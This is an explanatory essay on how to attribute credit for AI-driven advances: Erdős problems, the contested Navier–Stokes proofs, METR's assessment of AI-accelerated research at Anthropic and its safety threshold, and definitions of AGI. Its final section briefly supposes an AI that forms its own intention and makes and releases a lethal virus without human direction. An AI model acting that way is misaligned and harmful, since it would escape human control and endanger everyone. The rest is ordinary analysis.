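According to Scientific American, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had begun searching for earlier work with ChatGPT instead of Google, and it gave him a reference for one supposedly open problem. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from a university post to work at OpenAI, then used it to look for lost solutions to other problems. They found nine, plus partial solutions to 11 more. This was useful because an old solution can sit for decades in a paper that never mentions Erdős. But these ten problems had already been solved, so without GPT-5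 only the website would have been out of date.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, later set up a public record of what AI has contributed to Erdős problems. It has separate sections for full solutions, partial results, literature searches, formalizations (proofs translated into Lean) and joint work by people and AI. An entry's status can change if somebody finds an old paper with the same result.

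Tao attached several caveats. Generations of experts have failed to solve some Erdős problems, but hardly anyone has tried others, so a problem may have stayed open for fifty years through neglect. Some problems, as worded, have trivial solutions that Erdős can't have intended. People also report successes more often than failures, so nobody can work out a success rate from the record. The caveat about neglect matters most for attribution, because an AI that solves a problem any competent mathematician could have solved in an afternoon has contributed only an afternoon's work, however old the problem is.

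The word "solved" leaves out much of what happened with Problem 728 in January 2026. The problem is whether *a*!*b*! can divide *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)! for infinitely many *n* when *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by a large multiple of log *n*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found an argument, and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, translated it into Lean. Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous, but people had first worked out what Erdős must have meant and had given feedback on an initial attempt. Nobody found an earlier solution, but people did find similar results with similar proofs.

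### Does more autonomy mean less novelty?

In early 2026, Tao observed that the more autonomously an AI had worked on these results, the easier or less original its solution tended to be. Solutions found without human help were mostly short and used standard techniques, while harder problems needed people to guide the work. The way people used the tools may partly explain this pattern, since they were unlikely to let a model work unaided on a problem they expected it to fail.

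The trade-off looks much weaker after autumn 2026. In May, an OpenAI model had already refuted a 1946 conjecture by Erdős, as Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* describes. Erdős had proposed a limit on how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the model found arrangements that exceed it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called this the first autonomously produced AI result that he found exciting in itself.

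Epoch AI (2026) built a benchmark from 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. By the end of October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. The models it tested had published knowledge cutoffs of June or earlier, so they could not have memorized those solutions, although an older, forgotten paper might still contain one.

The Navier–Stokes proof was far harder than any of the early autonomous solutions, and AI agents did most of the mathematics. Its originality is less clear, because two human mathematicians had already developed an approach to the problem.

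### What each team proved

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize problems. One of them concerns the equation

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*,

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. A second equation, ∇·*u* = 0, keeps the fluid incompressible. If a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, mathematicians say that the equations "blow up". A real fluid can't do this, so at that point the equations would no longer describe one.

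Proving any one of the four statements in the official problem description resolves the problem. Under statements A and B, smooth flows with no outside force always stay smooth, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats periodically. Under statements C and D, flows in these two settings can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. The results below all show that a flow can break down, but they differ in the force they require and in whether the fluid has viscosity. Without viscosity (*ν* = 0), the equations are called the Euler equations.

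| Made public | Who | Equations that blow up | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | A version of Euler | Rough |
| September 7, 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Euler | Smooth |
| September 8, 2026 | OpenAI | Euler | None |
| September 8, 2026 | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |
| November 20, 2026 | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Euler | None |
| November 20, 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | None |

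Diego Córdoba, who works in Madrid, and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered the approach of using the outside force as a tool. Most experts had left the force out of the equations, according to Scientific American, because they assumed it would not affect whether a flow blows up.

Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, outlines their method. Here *N*(*u*) is the force required for a flow *u*. One starts with a gentle flow *u* and adds a correction *w* that varies over much shorter distances. This changes the required force by *N*(*u* + *w*) − *N*(*u*), so one looks for a *w* that makes the difference almost zero. Tao (2026) explains in a shorter post that the gentle flow amplifies *w* exponentially, while *w* hardly affects the gentle flow. Just before the blowup, *w* dominates the flow, and the next correction starts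 from there. After infinitely many corrections, the speed becomes infinite.

The difficulty is keeping the total force smooth. Suppose correction number *j* requires a force of size 10^(−2*j*) that varies 10^*j* times as fast as the original flow. The sizes add up to a finite total. Each derivative multiplies a term by 10^*j*, so the first derivatives shrink like 10^(−*j*) and also have a finite total. But the second derivatives are all about 1, so they have no finite total and the force is rough. If the sizes instead fell like 10^(−*j*²), every derivative would have a finite total and the force would be smooth. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had achieved a smooth force for a simpler equation, which describes flow through a porous material, but not for the Euler equations.

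Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their method about a year before the dispute. He worked with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who was doing this privately, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Progress was slow until August 15, 2026, when they got a proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Lean verified it a week later. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Buckmaster calls the first AI-generated proof "the most horrendous I have ever read". He and Alpöge were still rewriting it when they heard that word of their progress had reached OpenAI, so they published early.

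OpenAI announced its own proof 12 hours later. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), the company says it proved statements C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

The same announcement describes how people steered the work. On September 1, OpenAI's researchers set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. For Navier–Stokes, they gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others. They also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations blow up with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and passed them to the others.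 A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars.

In November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reported two proofs of blow-up without an outside force, both written with heavy AI assistance. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu produced a readable proof for the Euler equations, and Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations. The Navier–Stokes proof refutes statements A and B and also establishes C and D, so it is stronger than OpenAI's result.

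### How OpenAI came to the problem

Both sides agree that a rumor prompted OpenAI to start. On September 1, OpenAI heard that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumor was wrong about Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI later traced it to Buckmaster and Alpöge.

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on September 3 that the project was personal and had nothing to do with Anthropic. Three days later he spoke twice with that mathematician and Bubeck, who told him that an internal model had proved blowup for Navier–Stokes with an outside force. This alarmed Buckmaster because he knew of almost nobody else working on that route and did not think a model would choose it within days if simply given the problem.

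Buckmaster and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had used those sessions. By his account, OpenAI said that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer his question about training.

Buckmaster also says that Bubeck wanted to leave Alpöge out as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and said he had followed academic norms. Bubeck also said it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to author OpenAI's work.

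OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and says they accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. It acknowledges that the pair were first to obtain the result for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and says the proofs differ significantly. Buckmaster disputes that the approaches are different, according to Live Science.

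The headline in Tom's Hardware has Buckmaster saying that OpenAI "scraped" his Codex session, but he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, quotes him more carefully and says OpenAI may have used the private drafts, learned from a rumor that a particular route was promising, or found a similar method independently.

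OpenAI's choice of a route with an outside force is weak evidence that it used the drafts. Experts had neglected that route, but statements C and D explicitly allow a force, and OpenAI says it assigned every version of the problem. A company with thousands of agents can try a route that a professor with one year and one collaborator would skip. The rumor still mattered, since OpenAI says it launched the effort partly in response. But OpenAI had also just begun training a much stronger model, and would probably have tried it on famous problems soon anyway.

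### What logs could settle

OpenAI's logs should show when the researchers sent the first prompts and whether these included statements C and D. If agents were already working on C and D before Buckmaster's email of September 3, the email cannot explain the choice of route. The logs should also show which papers the agents read and which ideas came from the people who wrote the follow-up prompts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports Tao's complaint that AI companies rarely disclose failed approaches; a full log would include those approaches. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, but other mathematicians would also need access before they could consider the question settled.

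The agents' logs could not settle whether the model had learned from Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts in training. OpenAI began training the model on August 28, almost two weeks after the pair's breakthrough, so the drafts could have been in the training data. Removing names from a draft leaves its mathematics intact, as the Belgian essay points out. If Buckmaster supplied the drafts, OpenAI could search the training data for passages from them. Finding none would be good evidence that the model had not learned from them. If the search found a match, OpenAI would still have to train a model without those passages and repeat the experiment to see whether they had made a difference. Repeating the agents' work alone would cost millions of dollars.

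To learn whether OpenAI's proof uses Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas, mathematicians mainly need to compare the papers.

Other parts of the dispute are about norms, so logs can't be used to settle them. Understanding AI argues that the important issue is whether it is acceptable to hear of a colleague's promising work and then race to finish it first. In mathematics this is bad form, because if people feared it, they would keep their work secret until publication. The article concedes that some of OpenAI's behavior might have been reasonable in a contest with Anthropic. Alpöge worked for Anthropic but was doing this mathematics in his own time, so the two sides could sincerely disagree about which rules applied.

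### A paper by "OpenAI"

The title page of the Navier–Stokes paper lists a single author, "OPENAI". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper nevertheless acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. The Belgian essay objects that a company's name does not show who chose the strategy or what the in-house researchers and the agents each did.

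Mathematicians have accepted collective authors before. In 2009, dozens of them worked out a proof together in the comments of a blog and later published it under the name D. H. J. Polymath. Unlike OpenAI's record, the comments were public, and anyone can still read them to see who had which idea, so the collective name did little harm to attribution.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published an open letter. In the letter, included in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they name no company and accept that language models can now solve major open problems. They object that AI companies treat such problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians solve them to understand something. They write that companies often announce solutions in a rush, with no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier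 work, which raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* gives some support to the complaint, reporting that the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper has little of the explanation mathematicians usually provide.

A week later, the letter had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). But Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied there that the objections would age badly. He pointed out that people had already produced proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and said that it may likewise take many mathematicians working together to understand what an AI system produces. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers also declined to sign, and explained why in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026).

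Nguyen is probably right that mathematicians can understand such proofs afterwards. But understanding them doesn't automatically show where their ideas came from, especially if an agent read a paper and used its method without citing it.

### Removing one contributor at a time

Without any AI, the proof would almost certainly have come later. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been developing their method for about five years and had not reached a smooth force for the Euler equations. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine. Buckmaster and Alpöge made slow progress for most of a year even with language models, then broke through in August and verified the result within a week. The breakthrough may be due to better models or to the year of preparation. AI probably saved years, but nobody had recorded a forecast that could serve as a baseline.

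Attribution also depends on what counts as AI. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) described an independent paper by Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, who had found a promising candidate for blowup of the unforced Euler equations but had not yet proved that it leads to a blowup. He called the paper relatively "AI-light" because they had used AI mainly for searching the literature and for Lean. However, they had found the candidate itself with a neural network trained to satisfy the equations. They could have obtained much of the result without language models, but not without any machine learning.

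Without OpenAI's internal model, somebody else would probably have solved the Millennium problem very soon. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster's stronger result came 73 days after OpenAI's announcement, and that their paper credits Claude models throughout. They might have solved the problem even sooner if they had allowed an outside force. Before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that their method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes, and that a complete solution looked feasible in the near future. But he had probably read Buckmaster's statement, which already mentioned OpenAI's proof, so he may have known that the problem had been solved.

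So OpenAI's model probably brought the solution forward by ten weeks or less. That estimate is too low if the November proof drew on OpenAI's or if competition made the pair work faster. Buckmaster did say that after the September episode they "couldn't risk waiting" to publish. They left one part of the November proof, a numerical profile, unpublished, but released a cryptographic hash of it, a digital fingerprint that will let them show later that they had the profile on November 20.

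OpenAI's model can still count as a cause of the September proof because it reached the proof first. In the same way, a fire that burns down a house causes the damage even if a second fire arrives later.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa also brought the solution forward by only about ten weeks, if the November proof would have come at the same time without their work. This is a strange result, because Buckmaster and Alpöge's September results depended entirely on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on it too, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. But Tao describes the November proof for Navier–Stokes as following a different and widely expected route. That proof starts from a computer-built approximate solution that repeats itself on ever smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Similar techniques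 became the dominant approach in the years after Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to study blowup of the Euler equations in 2013.

That assumption is doubtful, since their method drew Buckmaster and Alpöge into this work together. Even if it were true, few mathematicians would give the two less credit. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. He was crediting them for having the idea when almost nobody else believed in it, and that credit does not depend on how soon a different idea would have worked.

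### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day as the two November proofs, Alpöge released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had generated with an internal AI model. The original hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that determines how prime numbers are distributed. The generalized version makes the same claim about a large family of related functions, so proving it also proves the original.

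Mathematicians knew whose method Buckmaster and Alpöge had extended for Navier–Stokes before they had read the proof. They got the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing its strategy, because it exists only as an enormous Lean file, and they have to extract the main ideas from the code. Tao reports that, on a very early look, the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to other parts of mathematics. Hundreds of people built that theory over more than half a century, and it may take a long time to work out which of their ideas the proof needed and which ideas are new.

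Tao sees one advantage in having a human author to ask, although Alpöge may not know where the model's ideas came from either. People are already assigning credit. Mathematicians are discussing the file in a thread titled "Alpöge Proves the Riemann Hypothesis", while Paktechstan, the news site that published Faisal's article, ran a headline about "Claude's Riemann Proof".

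## AI research: how much of its speed-up comes from AI

AI companies use their models to build the next ones. If this makes research faster, each new model could speed up work on the one after it, and capabilities might grow faster than anyone can test them or prepare for them. Forethought, a research group, examines an extreme version in which AI takes over the research and software improves faster and faster. Whether that happens depends partly on whether AI's improving research ability can outweigh the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which came out of an expert workshop in July 2025, reports that some observers see the current use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

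The disagreement has practical consequences because AI companies' safety policies commonly tie precautions, such as better protection against model theft, to capability thresholds. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which has two conditions according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from computing power or other inputs. Anthropic therefore has to determine what caused its own progress to know whether it has crossed the threshold.

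### What METR saw at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models and their risks, study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR spent 11 weeks on the work and published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount, code output and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

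METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

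Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. The lower figure suggests that part of the doubling is specific to Anthropic, which may have started from a low base. METR itself lists reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. The lower figure does not show what would have happened without AI, because the other companies also use AI in their research.

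The unreleased models make the acceleration more convincing. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with progress at the usual rate before and after it. But the steeper trend continues in three internal models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

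The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Companies can train models on such tasks more easily than on vague ones, like deciding which research project is worth a year's work, so the index could overstate progress in general. But METR also saw signs that the index had sometimes understated gains in real-world use. Better tests would help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

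### Computing power, staff and better methods

An acceleration does not show that AI caused it. Anthropic might have used more computing power, hired more people or found better methods.

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because its growth had not sped up. Steady growth in computing power can explain steady progress, but not a doubling of the pace. However, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and that could still have contributed to the acceleration.

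The same reasoning applies to staff. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, says the human research workforce was growing at a roughly constant rate before AI sped up the research, and that this growth helped sustain the earlier pace. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. METR had data on headcount and on which employees had contributed to which advances, so it could examine hiring as an explanation in more detail than outsiders can.

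Better methods are the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from AI's help. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed that approach before AI could do much research. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. For more recent advances, better methods are a rival explanation only if people would have found them just as quickly without AI. If AI wrote code that let researchers test a method in a week instead of a month, the method is part of how AI sped up the research.

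METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, 80% of the increase is 0.8, which leaves a pace of 1.2 without AI. Anthropic is then progressing

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would without AI. With the same 80% share, an acceleration of 1.3 would put AI's effect at about 1.2 times, and an acceleration of 3 would put it at about 2.1 times. The calculation also assumes that the causes simply add up, which they may not.

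There is little published evidence for the 80% figure. Training compute does not explain the acceleration, and METR considers the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI is mainly responsible for the current pace. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

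Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a longer explanation from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

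This is a reasonable concern, since a precise account of what makes AI research faster would help anyone doing it. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, and METR says the public should not have to rely on it this much for such important questions. Its staff disagreed about the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Readers are still better off than those of the MIT materials paper, because an outside group has at least confirmed that the data exist.

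The evidence covers one deployment of AI, at Anthropic, where researchers use internal models that competitors do not have, with tools and habits they have developed around them. Staff told METR that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting people, not by doing research fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. The year's acceleration is hard to attribute to a single model because staff kept switching to newer ones.

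### Why a fivefold gain on some tasks does not speed up everything fivefold

Suppose a research project takes ten days, and AI makes six days' worth of the work five times as fast. Those six days shrink to 1.2, but the other four days remain. The project now takes 5.2 days, so it goes 1.9 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s*,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

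With *f* = 0.6 and *s* = 5, the formula gives 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.12), or about 1.9. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole program.

| Speed-up on the tasks AI helps with | AI helps with 60% of the work | AI helps with 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 times | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 12 times | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 10 |

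If AI helps with only 60% of the work, even an infinitely fast AI cannot make the whole process more than 2.5 times as fast. Once AI is fast at that 60%, extending it to more of the work helps more than making it even faster at what it already does.

AI progress also does not speed up as much as researchers do. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, whatever the researchers discover. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates METR's assessment, estimates that engineers work 1.6 times as fast but that AI progress overall is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

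Cotra worked backward from a doubling of progress to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Suppose better software normally supplies 60% of progress and growth in training compute supplies 40%. If the contribution from compute stays the same and total progress doubles, software progress must rise by a factor *x*, where

0.6*x* + 0.4 = 2, so *x* ≈ 2.7.

If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally for software progress, doubling labor alone multiplies that progress by only √2. Multiplying progress by 2.7 therefore takes 2.7², or about 7, times as much labor. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times. She raises it to perhaps 10 because ideas get harder to find, and stresses that this is very uncertain. A tenfold gain here is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

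The two calculations make different assumptions about bottlenecks. If experiments took up half of a project and nothing could shorten or replace them, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of 2, and software progress could never reach the 2.7 in the example. In Cotra's model, researchers can make up for scarce computing power with more thought, for instance by designing better experiments or catching errors before running them. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

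Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code, but acknowledged that this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the real gain using a model in which people spend more of their effort on code when code takes less work to produce. If coding was originally half the work, the simplest version of the model gives a productivity gain of √8, or about 2.8 times. The result changes little under other assumptions about how easily code can substitute for other work. The estimate depends on the extra code being useful, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the model.

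### Why developers misjudge their own speed

IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed real tasks from software projects they had contributed to for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, but tasks took them 19% longer with it. Afterward, they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

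The trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is in late 2026, because it tested old models on a small group of people who knew their code unusually well. It is still good evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up, even right after doing the work. The researchers had no firm explanation. Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, suggested that people enjoy the chance of solving a problem at the press of a button and keep pressing it.

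METR's later data suggest that newer models do speed programmers up, according to its February 2026 progress report. But the trial had become less reliable because some programmers opted out. If those who benefit most from AI refuse to work without it, the trial will underestimate the speed-up. Suppose AI saves half of the participants 50% of their time and the other half 10%. The average saving is 30%, but if the first group drops out, the measured saving would be only 10%.

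Surveys avoid this problem but still have the one the trial exposed. When METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR cautioned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. In informal polls on Slack, those using the most capable internal model in October said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain is not a gain for the whole company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded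 to an earlier figure of 4 times by asking Anthropic to publish the question and how long people had spent answering it.

Cotra finds that the figure of 12 fits surprisingly well with her estimate that labor must be about 10 times as productive. The agreement is weak support for either number, because her estimate could easily have come out differently. If software supplies 80% of progress instead of 60%, the calculation above gives a factor of 5 instead of 7. Staff may also have been thinking of the tasks on which AI helps most. As the table shows, doing 60% of the work 12 times as fast makes the whole only 2.2 times as fast.

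### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic concluded in its first risk report of 2026, published in February, that the risk from automated research was low. METR's reviewers found that this conclusion rested mainly on survey answers from 16 employees. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the survey's size and how it framed its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do it entirely by itself.

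Anthropic's August report still called the risk low, but a commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the company as noticeably less sure than before. This was partly because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, which could therefore no longer measure how much better each new model was. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

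METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. In August, Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR's November estimate compares it with the company's past pace. On METR's central figures, Anthropic is going 2 times as fast as it used to and about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. The policy, as Cotra summarizes it, compares the present with a past rate and requires only that AI be a *plausible* cause of the difference. That is a low standard of proof, but it suits an early warning. On this reading, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

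Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to tell investors whether it had met the threshold. In the first week of November, it said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

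A company can act in time if it treats an expected doubling as sufficient grounds for action. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, and Anthropic finished training new models during that time. If the rule required an observed doubling, the company would often reach a conclusion only about models it had already replaced. It would also have a reason to keep arguing about how much of the acceleration was due to AI, although an early warning is meant to start preparations before anyone can be sure.

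But outsiders cannot check an expectation the way they could check a measurement. A company could slightly understate what it expects to avoid the duties, or slightly overstate it to impress investors. Anthropic's wording also leaves open whether AI had already doubled its pace, so the company could accept the threshold without conceding that its August report was wrong. Even if progress slows next year, Anthropic could say that its expectation was reasonable in November.

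Anthropic could make the expectation testable by publishing two forecasts of how fast its index will rise over the next six months, one with AI's help and one without, along with the method behind each. Outsiders could then compare the forecast that includes AI's help with the actual rise. The other would remain an estimate, but METR could check whether Anthropic had changed its method after seeing the result.

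## AGI and transformative AI: tests used in prizes, forecasts and contracts

Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research explicitly requires that AI plausibly be the reason for the faster progress. Many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, also require a causal link, but only implicitly. If AGI means AI that transforms the economy, anyone who says AGI has arrived is claiming both that the economy has changed enormously and that AI changed it.

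*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives a good reason to define AGI by its effects. People care about AGI because of what it would do to work, so a definition based on work measures what matters to them. The paper also gives the main objection, that economic value is not a cognitive property. Such a definition mixes what a system can do with what it costs to put to use. It also requires attributing effects to AI, a difficulty that came up in a prize competition in 2022.

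### The Future Fund's definition

The Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, put the probability of AGI by the start of 2043 at 20%. Anyone whose analysis moved that figure down to 10% or up to 45% would win $500,000.

The definition starts from an imagined world in which a computer program can do any job a person can, including managing companies with no human employees, for $25 an hour or less. AGI counts as developed once AI systems "power a comparably profound transformation (in economic terms or otherwise)".

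Applying this test requires first deciding how large a transformation the imagined world would bring. Beckstead guessed "pretty large" but let entrants make their own assumptions. As a result, someone who thinks cheap substitutes for all human labor would raise economic growth to only 5% a year would recognize AGI much sooner than someone who predicts 30%, even though the first person expects less of AI.

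We also have to decide whether AI "powered" the change. Suppose growth would be 3% a year with neither AI nor cheap fusion energy, 6% with either one alone, and 12% with both. AI then accounts for 3 of the 9 extra percentage points if we add it to the world with neither, and for 6 if we remove it from the world with both. If the imagined world would also have grown by 12%, the transformation is large enough, but we can't tell from the word "power" whether AI's share has to be a third or two thirds.

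The prizes could be awarded without settling how to read the definition of AGI, because they depended on changing the fund's views and not on AGI arriving. But two entrants who expected the same future could still give different probabilities if they read the definition differently. FTX then went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid.

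### A catastrophe that people cause with AI

The definition also had a caveat that human extinction, or a drastic loss of humanity's potential, "automatically counts", because it might not show up as economic growth. A reader asked about a case in which people used AI to make a virus they could not have made without it, and the virus wiped out humanity. Taken literally, the caveat meant that AGI would have been developed in that case, even if the AI was a narrow tool.

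The reply conceded the wording was imperfect and said this case would not count. It would probably count if the AI had formed the intention itself and made and released the virus without human direction, even if AI could not yet replace all human labor.

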